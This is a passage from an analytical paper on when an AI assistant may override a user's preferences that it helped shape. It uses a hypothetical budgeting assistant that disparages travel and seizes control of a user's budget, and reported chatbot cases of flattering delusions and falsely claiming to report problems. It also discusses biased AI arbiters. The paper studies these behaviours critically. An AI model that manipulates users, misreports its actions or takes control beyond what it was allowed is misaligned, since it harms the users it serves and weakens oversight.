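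The main advantage of letting the camper keep the defence is that he still has every reason to save the town, and he may be liable for its destruction if he doesn't. If he lost the defence, he could be committing a crime by burning the field while a stranger beside him burned it lawfully. The owner of the field could then lawfully stop the camper, even if that meant losing the town.

Alexander (2013), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, agrees with much of this but denies that there is a theoretical problem. In his example, a woman blows up a dam to flood an enemy's farm. The water will now destroy a town unless she diverts it onto the farm, which she does. Diverting the water was right, and arguably her duty, but blowing up the dam was wrong. We can judge each act at the time she did it, and the second being right doesn't make the first any less wrong. Alexander also thinks that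 results don't affect culpability, so she would be just as culpable if the farm hadn't flooded.

*Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats* (Finkelstein and Katz, 2008) describes several difficulties with tracing guilt back to an earlier act. Suppose a man has himself hypnotised so that he will commit a burglary. He is responsible for his actions when he visits the hypnotist, but he has not yet entered the building, and when he does, he is no longer responsible.

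Finkelstein and Katz see more promise in a proposal by the German legal scholar Joachim Hruschka, although he developed it mainly for excuses such as insanity. Hruschka holds that people have a separate duty not to put themselves in a position where they may have to break the law. Someone who breaches this duty and then does harm loses the defence. This is close to a no-reliance rule, but its limits are unclear. A man who buys a painting he hates in order to destroy it has also arranged his own defence, because destroying it before he bought it would have been a crime. Nobody wants to punish him, and Hruschka doesn't explain what makes his case different.

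These approaches lead to different results for Maya. If the assistant forfeits its defence, it must give back control of her budget, even if she is bad with money. On Robinson's approach, the takeover stands if it would have been justified for anyone, including an adviser who had never spoken to her. The company is then responsible for the remarks about waste, and more so if it designed them to produce takeovers than if it ignored the risk that they would. Alexander would also judge the takeover separately, but if the company knowingly took an unjustified risk with the remarks, he would hold it just as culpable if Maya had ignored them and gone on her trip.

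Comparing the assistant with an uninvolved adviser is useful even without a no-reliance rule. Few people would let a stranger take control of an adult's finances because she had lost interest in travel, so the assistant's takeover already looks unjustified. The welfare rule makes this harder to see because it gives the assistant a permission that no human adviser has. But if a developer or court accepts that rule, Robinson's approach leaves the assistant in charge of the budget.

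Robinson's argument is also weaker for a budget than for a firebreak. A firebreak works equally well whoever burns it, but an assistant scored on savings growth will probably run Maya's budget worse than her sister would. Everyone in the town can see the fire, whereas the only evidence that Maya's preference is defective may be the assistant's own judgement. Keeping a defence available to whoever caused the danger makes sense if that person is as good a rescuer as anyone else, which Maya's assistant is not.

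Punishing a company for the earlier influence deters it only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose controlling a user's budget is worth $40 to the company, and investigators can prove improper influence in one case out of 20. The fine would have to exceed $800 per proven case to make the practice unprofitable. A no-reliance rule could remove the gain directly if the company had to give up control whenever it couldn't show that its reason for taking control was independent of its own influence on the user.

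### Three versions of the no-reliance rule

A no-reliance rule must specify whether any causal contribution triggers it, or only foreseeable or wrongful influence. A different story about Maya helps separate these options. She asks her assistant for a cheap room near her sister, and it books one in a casino hotel. She starts gambling there and within a few months is losing her rent money. The assistant judges her gambling compulsive and proposes to block her payments to the casino against her wishes.

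| Trigger | Blocking the casino payments | Taking over the budget after the talk about waste | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any causal contribution | Forbidden if the booking contributed to her gambling | Forbidden if the remarks contributed to her loss of interest in travel | What she would have wanted without the assistant's influence |
| Foreseeable influence | Forbidden only if there was reason to expect it, such as a history of gambling | Forbidden if testing would have shown that such remarks put users off travel | Tests on users, and what the company knew or could have found out |
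| Wrongful influence | Allowed, unless the assistant did something like hide a payment from the casino | Allowed, unless it was wrong to disparage travel while hiding the savings score | Conversation logs, the scoring system and a standard for wrongful influence |

A rule against relying on any defect the system helped cause would forbid almost every override by an assistant that someone has used for a long time, since even a small weekly chance of influence adds up. The Supreme Court refused to apply such a broad rule to the police because it would have shrunk a well-established exception. That is less of a concern here, because budgeting apps have no established practice of overruling competent adults.

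Evidence is the harder problem. The company could withhold the remarks from a random group of users and compare that group with the rest. Suppose 30% of the users who hear the remarks give up travelling, compared with 20% of those who don't. Then at least a third of the users who heard the remarks and gave up travelling would not have done so without them. But nobody can tell from these figures whether Maya was one of those users. Whichever side has to prove its account of why she changed her mind will lose, so the burden of proof may matter more than the wording of the rule.

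A rule based on foreseeable influence avoids some of this, since it depends on what the company could have predicted about its users in general. The Supreme Court's main worry about foreseeability was that officers couldn't apply it at the door. It wondered how they should estimate the risk if the suspect might be behind any of 3, 10 or 20 doors. Software companies have months to make such estimates and can run a comparison like the one above before release. A regulator could also set a threshold in advance, such as a shift in 1% of users.

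Robinson's difficulty about the muffler also arises here, because it isn't obvious what the company must have foreseen. The team that chose the savings score could have predicted the remarks about waste, and the team that wrote the welfare rule could have predicted that it would apply to people who had lost interest in something, but perhaps nobody predicted the takeover. It would be better to require only that the company could have foreseen the kind of preference its welfare rule discounts. The requirement should also cover what reasonable testing would have revealed, because otherwise companies would have a reason not to test.

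A rule based on wrongful influence is closest to *Kentucky v. King*. Someone applying it could check the logs for what the assistant said and would not have to estimate how often such remarks change people's minds. But the Court could rely on a long line of decisions about what the Fourth Amendment allows, and no comparable body of law covers everyday persuasion by AI systems. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative and deceptive techniques, but only when they materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Ten months of open remarks about the cost of flying would probably not qualify, so an assistant could lawfully cause a preference and then override it.

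For takeovers like the one in Maya's story, foreseeable influence seems the best trigger for the rule, with the burden of proof on the company. The necessary tests are practical, and mistakes do little harm. If the rule wrongly stops the assistant, Maya keeps control of her money, and the assistant can still warn her. Mistakes do more harm in the casino story, where she may lose her home while the assistant does nothing.

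### When the system owes a rescue

If a chatbot has encouraged a user's delusion, a no-reliance rule seems to forbid it from citing the delusion as a reason to act against the user's wishes, though a chatbot that played no part in the delusion could do so. The rule therefore seems to place the tightest restrictions on the systems most responsible for putting someone in danger.

The law often does the opposite. Robinson notes that someone who creates a danger can be liable for failing to remove it when he could do so at little risk to himself. Under the Model Penal Code, it is a crime to start a fire, know that it is endangering lives, and fail to take reasonable steps to put it out. Alexander makes the same point about the woman at the dam, who would arguably have committed a worse wrong if she had let the water reach the town.

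These duties matter for chatbots because some users have come to serious harm. In August 2025 the New York Times reported on Allan Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto with no history of mental illness. Over three weeks he spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT, which convinced him that he had discovered a new mathematical theory with extraordinary powers. He asked more than 50 times whether it was real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He began to recover after he described the theory to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false.

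Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from letting his family find out about them. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

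OpenAI acknowledged that August that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In September it introduced parental controls that can alert parents if a teenager seems to be in acute distress, and it began rerouting sensitive conversations, which angered users of GPT-4o. In October it estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Since January 2026, California law has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts that includes referring them to crisis services. This duty applies whether or not the chatbot contributed to the danger.

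Some of these cases don't conflict with a no-reliance rule. If a user was suicidal before he opened the chatbot, the danger to his life would have been a ground for acting anyway. Only a rule triggered by any causal contribution would stop the chatbot from relying on it. Brooks's case is harder, because he might never have had the delusion without ChatGPT. A no-reliance rule based on foreseeable influence could well have covered it, since OpenAI knew by then that its model could be too flattering.

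### What a duty to repair allows

One reply is that a system can have a duty to repair damage without having permission to take over. A no-reliance rule should prevent a system from gaining authority through damage it caused, but it can still let the system undo that damage by the least intrusive means that will work. The system can stop influencing the person, disclose what happened and bring in someone else.

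A system can usually end its influence on someone without overriding them. Brooks might have wanted ChatGPT to keep praising his theory, but if it had stopped, he would still have been free to believe whatever he liked. The change can be painful for someone who has come to depend on a chatbot, so the system should explain it rather than just become distant.

Disclosure means telling the user that the system encouraged the belief and had no good reason to. This is easy to require but hard to do well, because the same system that misled the user makes the disclosure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed Brooks's conversations and found that ChatGPT had falsely told Brooks it was reporting the problem to OpenAI for review. A disclosure would be more reliable if the company based it on its records of the conversation and the user could check it against them.

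Bringing in another person can help when the user no longer has a reliable way to check what the system tells him. In Brooks's case another chatbot was enough, but a friend or a doctor can also notice things the user leaves out. If the allegations in the Raine case are true, part of the harm was that ChatGPT kept his family away, and bringing them in would have directly reversed that. Involving someone overrides the user's preference only if he refuses and the system contacts somebody anyway, which needs a stronger justification.

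How far the system may go also depends on how often it is wrong. OpenAI's figure of 0.07% would be about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Suppose a detector finds 90% of them, or 504,000, but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, or about 8 million. It would then raise about 16 false alarms for every correct one. At that rate, a gentle question or a suggestion to talk to a friend might be acceptable, but the company would need much better evidence in each case before contacting someone's family.

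Disclosure may also be too slow. Suppose a man in Brooks's position tells an assistant with access to his bank account to spend his life savings on developing his theory. He has never spent money like this before, and the assistant has been praising the theory for weeks. The assistant could hold the payment for a day, tell him why, and urge him to show the theory to a mathematician. This is a brief restoring override, since it keeps his money where he wanted it before the influence. The duty to repair seems to justify it because the loss could be permanent and a day's delay would do little harm. This doesn't settle whether the assistant should be the one to decide that the situation is an emergency.

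According to Alexander, someone who has a duty to rescue still may not commit a greater wrong than the one he would prevent. For example, a parent may not save her child from an oncoming trolley by diverting it onto five workers. An assistant that has caused a bad purchase could therefore delay the payment, but not lock the user out of his account for a year.

The duty does not justify most substituting overrides. Once the payment is on hold and someone else is advising the man, the delusion does not justify the assistant choosing his investments or deciding whether he keeps his job. Those decisions would rest on the assistant's own view of what he should want, and it has just been badly wrong about him for weeks. They would also give it more control than it had before it misled him, which a no-reliance rule is meant to prevent.

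Immediate danger to life is an exception. If a man wanted to die before he used the chatbot, and the chatbot has made things worse, restoring his earlier preference would be absurd. Calling for help against his wishes is a substituting override because it relies on a judgement about what he should want. The duty to repair still supports it, but only to keep him safe until people who can help take over. Banning every substituting override would therefore be too strict, and it would be better to ban only those that last longer, or reach further, than the danger requires.

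The rescue doesn't excuse the earlier influence. On both Robinson's and Alexander's approaches, a company that responds well to a crisis can still be answerable for helping to cause it. Otherwise, it could treat the influence as harmless as long as it had a good emergency procedure.

For Maya, the duty to repair requires much less than a takeover. The assistant should tell her about the savings score and the ten months of remarks, stop making them, and suggest that she call her sister. If the last affordable fare is about to expire, the assistant might hold a refundable seat for a day while she decides. If she still doesn't want to go, it should release the seat.

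## Can the user's earlier judgement break the loop?

A no-reliance rule stops the assistant from using Maya's change of mind as a reason to take over, but it doesn't settle which of her views about the trip should count. One proposal is to follow her January judgement. The assistant would then book the trip regardless of what she wants in November or how she came to want it.

This cuts the link between the defect judgement and the override. If Maya's January view replaces her November one, the assistant gains nothing from the defect judgement, because the only override it can make is to restore her earlier view. Talking about waste for ten months wouldn't raise its savings score either, since the fare would still be spent. The assistant could still influence Maya, and she might end up on a flight she no longer wants to take, but it would have no more authority over her budget in November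 than it had in January.

Applied to all users, this becomes the rule "always obey the earlier wish", which would have bound Alice even after she had recovered. It is easier to defend if Maya asks for it herself as a pre-commitment, which psychiatrists have some experience with.

### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

Someone with bipolar disorder may know from experience that during a manic episode she will do herself great damage and refuse treatment. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, observe that her most rational course may be to commit in advance to treatment, even if she is unwilling when the time comes. Psychiatrists call such a commitment a self-binding directive or a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could safely hear the Sirens. *Opportunities and risks of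 self-binding directives* explains that patients can't revoke these directives in the circumstances they wrote them for.

The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008 and revised it in 2020. According to the text published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's service for official notices, a patient aged 16 or over draws up the directive with the clinician responsible for her care. It has to describe:

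- the circumstances in which she must receive compulsory care to prevent serious harm
- the care she accepts and its maximum duration
- the circumstances in which the care ends
- how long the directive is valid
- which relatives or friends to contact

An independent doctor or other approved expert states whether she is capable of weighing her own interests. She, the clinician and the medical director then date and sign the directive. She can change or withdraw it later only through the same procedure, including a new statement about her capacity. She can therefore change her mind while she is well, but a refusal during an episode doesn't cancel the directive.

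The directive also does not authorise treatment by itself. According to *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, a judge must authorise it after checking that the patient has a mental disorder, that the disorder creates a risk of harm, and that the care is proportionate and a last resort. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) report in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* that this can take more than four weeks, by which time much of the damage may be done. A draft amendment would shorten the procedure and allow temporary care in the meantime (Internetconsultatie.nl, *Memorie van toelichting*).

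Few Dutch patients have such a directive. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven who did, along with 13 professionals and a policy expert. Many valued being able to start treatment early. One patient said that without the directive nobody could have admitted them, because they never became dangerous enough. Deciding when to activate a directive was sometimes difficult. The interviews also suggested that a directive can make compulsion unnecessary, because patients may accept treatment when reminded of what they decided while well. An assistant could similarly show Maya what she wrote in January, without overriding her.

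The best evidence on what patients think comes from a 2017 survey of the charity Bipolar UK's mailing list, which 932 people with bipolar disorder completed. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, report that 719 of them (77%) thought self-binding was a good idea, 120 (13%) were neutral and 90 (10%) were against it. They then analysed the reasons given by 565 people. Of the 463 in favour, 411 (89%) said illness distorted their thinking. Of the 65 against, 26 said their thinking when unwell was valid.

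In *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier analysis of the same survey, Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues (2019) found that 69% both liked the idea and were willing to draw up a plan with a doctor. The odds of this were less than half as high for people who distrusted health professionals as for people who trusted them. The survey probably overstates support. Only 5.6% of the mailing list responded, people already interested in planning ahead were more likely to respond, and the question began by mentioning that some people think self-binding is a good idea.

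These results don't transfer easily to Maya. Most of the patients who favoured self-binding thought their judgement was impaired during episodes, and many had been through several and recovered. No assistant has ever talked Maya out of something before, so she can't know in January what it would be like. More importantly, Scholten and colleagues hold that it is wrong to override a refusal if the patient still has the capacity to decide. Maya has that capacity in November, so a directive on the Dutch model would never take effect against her. And if people bind themselves mainly to those they trust, an assistant scored on their savings is a poor candidate for that trust.

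Dutch law also gives more force to advance requests for compulsory care than to advance refusals of it. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, doctors may treat a psychiatric patient against her advance refusal if she meets the legal criteria for involuntary treatment. There may be good reasons for this in a psychiatric emergency. A budgeting assistant that followed the same pattern would honour Maya's earlier wishes when they gave it more control but not when they gave it less.

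### May an earlier self bind a later one?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will one day inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but fears losing his ideals as he ages. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to, and tells her to think of the man who asks as someone else. In middle age, he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

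Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably feel that she is still bound. She made her promise to the young man, and if the middle-aged man is in effect a different person, he can't release her from it. The obvious objection is that he is the same person. He remembers asking for the promise, and he will have to live without the land. The young man could also be wrong that losing his ideals would corrupt him. The older man might say that he was naive at 25 and has since learned something about running an estate.

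The nobleman's case is the best precedent for holding Maya to her earlier judgement, because he is competent throughout. But he foresaw that his views would change and asked his wife to hold him to his earlier ones, whereas Maya never asked her assistant to do this.

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem in dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems very happy. He imagines that years earlier she had signed an instruction to refuse life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Dworkin distinguishes her experiential interests, such as enjoying her day, from her critical interests, which concern what makes her life as a whole a good one. He argues that Margo can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so the view she formed when she was able to should stand, even though she is enjoying herself now.

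Agnieszka Jaworska replied in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) that many people with dementia can still value things, not merely want them. They think some things are worth caring about, and their self-respect may depend on living up to these values. They may need help to act on their values, but the values still have authority over how others should treat them.

Dworkin and Jaworska disagree about how much ability someone needs before her present view outweighs her past one, but Maya in November has more than enough by either standard. Dworkin follows Margo's earlier instruction because she can't make a new decision of the same kind, but Maya can. Both views therefore count against letting Maya's January judgement override her November one simply because it came first.

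Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) describes a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for all of them rather than choosing between them. Someone deciding whether to adopt a child should give some weight to the parent she would become, even if she doesn't currently want children. She may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for her. If Maya went without restaurants last year to pay for this year's trip, her November self has a reason to consider what that money was for.

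Pettigrew's approach seems sensible for a person making her own decision, but he admits that it doesn't fix how much weight each self is owed. That matters if an assistant does the weighing. Suppose January Maya values the trip at +10 and November Maya at −6, on a scale that both accept. If January gets weight $w$ and November gets the rest, the trip is worth

$$10w - 6(1-w) = 16w - 6$$

This is positive only if $w$ is above 0.375. Weights of 0.3 and 0.45 both look reasonable, and an assistant scored on savings would do better with 0.3.

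Scholten and colleagues compared the views of patients, relatives and professionals in the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom. These groups worried about practical matters, such as whether anyone could find the directive in a crisis, and rarely about whether a past self could bind a present one. That is understandable if patients see their judgement when well as their own and their judgement in a crisis as the effect of an illness, but Maya has no such easy way to tell which of her judgements is really hers.

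### What happens when a system serves the earlier self

In the notation used above for normative ambiguity, relying on the user's January judgement means choosing the policy $\pi$ that maximises $V_{\theta_0}(\pi)$, where $\theta_0$ is the user's initial state of mind. Carroll and colleagues call this the initial-reward objective. They show that it can go wrong in two ways, even though changing how people evaluate things can't change the score and so seems to give the system no reason to influence them.

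Relying on the user's earlier judgement can lock people into their old preferences. Suppose Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the developers record his preferences. Judged by those preferences, the best policy is to show him conspiracy content forever and, if he loses interest, to turn him back into a believer, even though he would no longer want to see any of it. Asking him again every few months doesn't reliably help, because as long as he is a believer he will keep saying he wants to remain one.

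The objective can also reward a system for influencing people to abandon the preferences it is supposed to serve. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, whose story they adapted from another of Parfit's. Serving Derek's original ambition to be a poet means pushing him into a life that makes him lose that ambition. Each further step is then worth −10 by his new preferences, or −100 over ten steps, but none of that counts towards the score. They show that changing the numbers in the example can make this loss as large as one likes.

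Something similar could happen to Maya. An assistant pursuing her January wish might remind her of her sister every day, and make her feel guilty whenever she hesitated, until she dreaded the visits but kept making them. Using her earlier judgement as the standard removes the assistant's reason to change her mind to get a better score, but it doesn't prevent changes that are a side effect of giving her what she asked for.

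Carroll and colleagues consider several alternatives, three of which bear directly on Maya. The assistant could serve the preferences she would have had without it. Its objective would then be

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_0)\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy of doing nothing and $R_\theta$ is how she would rate a step in state $\theta$. Each possible Maya counts in proportion to how likely she would have been without the assistant. The assistant would therefore allow for Maya's rent increase, and she wouldn't be stuck with a wish from before it. One cost is that the assistant can't help her become wiser than she would have been by herself. Nor does the method save Derek, who would have gone on wanting to be a poet if nobody had interfered. The assistant still pushes him.

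A stricter option is to let the assistant satisfy Maya's wishes at each moment, but only in ways that let her preferences develop as they would have without it. This rules out influence. But in Carroll and colleagues' model, a person's state includes her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. Telling Maya that her airline has gone bankrupt would change her state, so it would break the constraint unless she would have found out at the same time anyway. In most of their examples, the only policy that satisfies the constraint is to do nothing.

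The assistant could instead act only where every version of Maya agrees that acting is at least as good as doing nothing:

$$V_\theta(\pi) \ge V_\theta(\pi_0) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

The system picks a policy from those that pass, choosing one it can't improve for any version of the user without making things worse for another. This permits influence that every version would welcome. The assistant could find Maya a cheaper electricity contract, since no version of her wants to pay more for the same electricity. But her January and November selves disagree about the trip, so the assistant would have to leave it alone. For Bob and the tired user with the exercise trainer, inaction is the only policy that passes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers should ask whether to build a system at all if it has no room to do anything clearly good.

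The last option is less drastic than it sounds for Maya's assistant, because a budgeting app can be useful without assessing how often its user sees her sister. The same rule would be bad for a therapy chatbot, whose users come to it because they want to change.

### Estimating what she would have wanted

Two of these alternatives require an estimate of what Maya would have wanted without the assistant. Carroll had earlier worked on such estimates for recommender systems. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) points out that even systems that plan only one step ahead can shift what users like. It proposes learning from past interactions how preferences respond to recommendations, then using this to predict, before a new system is released, how it would shift them. Designers choose a "safe policy", such as random recommendations, and penalise systems for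 shifting users' preferences too far from what they would have been under that policy.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), the later version of the work, reports that penalised systems stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than unpenalised ones. But it acknowledges that there is no ground truth for human preferences. Researchers can check whether their model predicts what people click on and, if it does, infer that it is probably right about what people want. They also have to assume how preferences turn into choices. The estimates therefore depend on the sort of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed no amount of behavioural data can replace.

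Armstrong and colleagues offer a more general method, which they explain with an envelope. Suppose we tell an agent to pursue whatever goal someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change that goal, so it has to find out what it is. If we tell it to pursue whatever goal will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. But if we tell it to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope in an hour *if we had never switched it on*, writing its own message doesn't help, because that message contains no information about what would otherwise have been there. We can do the same for any learning process by fixing a default policy and defining the goal as whatever the process would have learned under that policy.

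In the grid experiment with the two parents, the counterfactual agent's goal was whatever the mother would say if the agent walked straight to her. The table gives the reward each agent earned under that goal.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each parent equally likely to say either, independently | 2.45 | 5.0 |
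| Both the same, equally likely to be either | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent walked to the mother just to hear an answer it could have predicted, while the counterfactual agent went directly to the money. In the third case, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It earned 5.2 by its own reckoning, but the mother would have disagreed with him half the time.

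These results show that the method removes the incentive to look for a convenient answer, but not that the mother was the right parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues treated her answer as the correct one when scoring, so the counterfactual agent had an advantage by design. Somebody would have to make a similar choice for Maya by deciding whether, by default, the assistant would have kept quiet about travel, mentioned fares when asked, or not existed.

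Anyone can read a note that Maya wrote in January, but like the envelope from an hour ago, it may be out of date. What she would have wanted in November without the assistant is a better standard in principle, but someone has to estimate it. If the assistant does so, it regains much of the discretion that the method was meant to remove. For an ordinary user with an ordinary app, the note seems the better choice if it is easy to update.

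### Where a commitment can go wrong

If Maya writes her commitment in March, after two months of remarks about waste, it may simply preserve what the assistant has taught her, as with Bob the believer. If the commitment stops the assistant from gaining by changing her mind in November, the assistant has more to gain by shaping what she writes in January. It could suggest a template in which she hands over her whole budget "in case I get careless". The people in Scholten and colleagues' comparison shared ethicists' concern about undue influence during drafting. As a remedy, Scholten and colleagues discuss involving a person the patient trusts or a neutral party. They also note that relatives aren't always neutral, and Maya's sister has an obvious interest in the trip.

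The commitment may also block a good change of mind. Maya's sister might move to the next street, or Maya might decide after a lot of thought that she would rather see her friends. An expiry date helps with slow changes, and letting Maya cancel early helps with sudden ones. But if cancelling is easy, the commitment becomes riggable, since the assistant could talk her into cancelling.

A waiting period is a reasonable compromise, though it won't make the influence wear off. In the side experiment on social media by Velez and colleagues, about 60% of the shift in people's views remained three weeks after the conversations ended. Two weeks of silence from the assistant would therefore leave most of its influence on Maya in place, but it would give her time to read what she wrote in January and talk to someone else.

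People's answers also vary when nobody is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as their number of dependants, the years of life they stood to gain and their past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, and six cases came up twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. On average, participants departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and did so more often when the trade-offs were difficult.

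We can use these figures to estimate how often a comparison between January and November would mislead. Suppose someone departs from her usual answer with probability $p$ each time, independently. Two of her answers will then differ with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

which is 11% for $p$ = 0.06 and 32% for $p$ = 0.2. So if an assistant asked Maya once in January and once in November, and her wishes were no steadier than these, it could find a "change" up to a third of the time without having influenced her at all. Asking twice on each occasion helps a good deal. The chance that both answers depart from her usual one is $p^2$, or at most 4%. The true figure is probably higher, because someone who is tired or annoyed on Monday may still be so on Tuesday. A wish to see one's sister is also likely to be steadier than a view about imaginary patients.

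Some of the instability in the study followed a pattern, with some participants gradually coming to rely on fewer features of the patients. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants could have been tired and taking shortcuts, or could have worked out what mattered to them. An AI system should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but the choices look the same in both. The researchers conclude that systems need information about people's reasons as well as their choices. Maya's commitment should therefore include her reason for wanting the trip, so that she can later check whether that reason still holds.

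### A commitment for Maya

Here is a commitment that takes account of these problems. The details are invented, and other users would want different ones.

| Term | What Maya writes |
|---|---|
| Date | 3 January, before she installs the assistant, and confirmed on 10 January |
| Reason | She wants to know her nieces while they are young |
| Scope | One trip a year to her sister, for up to $600, and nothing else in her budget |
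| Trigger | She asks to cancel the trip or to use the money for something else |
| Effect | The assistant keeps the money aside for 14 days, shows her this note and a log of everything it has told her about travel, and doesn't bring the subject up |
| Way out | She repeats the request after 14 days, or cancels at once if her rent goes up, she loses her job or her sister can't have her |
| Expiry | 31 December, with no automatic renewal |
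| Who reads the trigger | Her friend Ana, who gains nothing from the trip or from Maya's savings |

A request that anyone can recognise triggers the commitment, so neither Ana nor the assistant has to decide whether Maya's judgement is sound. Ana only has to check whether Maya made the request and whether one of the reasons for cancelling at once applies.

The commitment delays Maya's decision but doesn't veto it. A veto would be hard to justify when she is competent and may have good reasons she didn't foresee in January. If the commitment takes effect when it isn't needed, she waits two weeks to cancel a holiday. Someone with a history of gambling might reasonably choose a stricter block on casino payments that only the friend can lift, much as only the nobleman's wife could release him.

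Renewing the note needs some care, because by next January Maya will have spent a year with the assistant. She could write the new note with Ana, away from the app and with the old note in front of her. If the new note drops the trip, she should at least be able to explain why she no longer took her nieces into account.

When Maya asks to cancel in November, she gets her note and a log of ten months of remarks, and two weeks later she either goes or doesn't. Either way, the assistant doesn't get control of her restaurant bills or her new coat. But if she cancels, $600 goes into savings and the assistant's score rises, so it still has a reason to disparage travel. The company could remove that reason by counting the $600 as spent from the day she signs, whatever she later does with it.

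## Can an independent arbiter break the loop?

Most users won't have written a note like Maya's before an assistant starts to influence them. When one of them drops a plan after months of remarks from an assistant, an arbiter could judge whether the new preference is defective. An arbiter is a person, body or system other than the one that influenced the user.

An arbiter stops the assistant from declaring a defect on its own authority, but an accurate arbiter can still complete the loop. Suppose ten months of the assistant's talk about waste ruined Maya's judgement about money. An honest arbiter would confirm the defect, and if the assistant then took over her budget, it would gain control through damage it had caused. The arbiter therefore also has to ask what caused the defect and who should act on it.

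### What independence requires

The arbiter should have had no part in shaping the preference. Maya's brother-in-law, who said every Sunday that travel was a waste, would be judging a preference he had helped to produce, and he would probably overlook his own remarks.

The arbiter also should not gain from the override. If the company chooses the arbiter, pays it for each case and can replace it every year, an arbiter that refuses most takeovers will soon lose the work. The company's interest in controlling budgets then affects the verdict much as the savings score affected the assistant.

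The arbiter should also be prone to different errors than the assistant. If it tends to misjudge the same users, it will repeat the assistant's mistake about Maya, and the company can then claim that two judges agreed.

Finally, the arbiter needs a record that the assistant didn't write. A summary saying that Maya "has withdrawn from travel" could be true and still leave out the ten months of remarks. Summaries can also distort unintentionally. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the models it tested changed the framing of an interview or product review in about 15% of summaries, and one did so in 34.5%. Framing can change a verdict. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), models gave a different category of recommendation in 32% of cases when the same probabilities were presented as losses instead of gains. The arbiter should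 read the original conversations, from a copy that the assistant can't edit. It should also hear from Maya, although by November she may describe travel in the assistant's words.

### A second AI model

Another AI model could review Maya's case within seconds and at little cost. But models tend to favour their own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 clinical questions and then rank all eight answers to each. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did, even though it wasn't told who wrote which answer. Naming the writers made the bias slightly smaller. Some models may have been right to rank their own answers higher, but not all of them, since the eight answers to a question can't all be better than average.

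Using a different model as the arbiter doesn't fully remove the problem. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 judgements from four families of open models. No model judged its own answers, but each still gave its own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did. Part of the effect seems to come from familiarity, because judges favoured text they found easier to predict. *CAREBench* (2026) found a modest version of the same bias when newer models judged whether answers about child safety were acceptable. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges also gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to theirs, even after allowing for accuracy.

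There is some evidence that models don't prefer their own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. The models showed no detectable extra preference for their own text, though the data couldn't rule out an effect of up to about four percentage points. But all five strongly preferred model-written text, choosing GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people.

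None of these studies had a model judge whether somebody's preference was defective. Still, an AI arbiter in Maya's case might compare a polished brief from her assistant with three hurried lines from her, and the brief would have an advantage unrelated to the facts. Narrow questions may help. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persisted when judges used a list of criteria, but was comparatively low for criteria that were easier to verify. It is therefore safer to ask an AI arbiter whether Maya has missed a rent payment than whether her view of travel is really hers.

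Shared errors are a more serious problem than favouritism, because they would remain even if the arbiter read only the original record. Here is an example with invented numbers. Two judges each wrongly find a defect in 20% of sound preferences, and the assistant may override the user only if both find one. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 4% of cases. If their errors have correlation $\rho$, and $p$ is the error rate of each, both are wrong with probability

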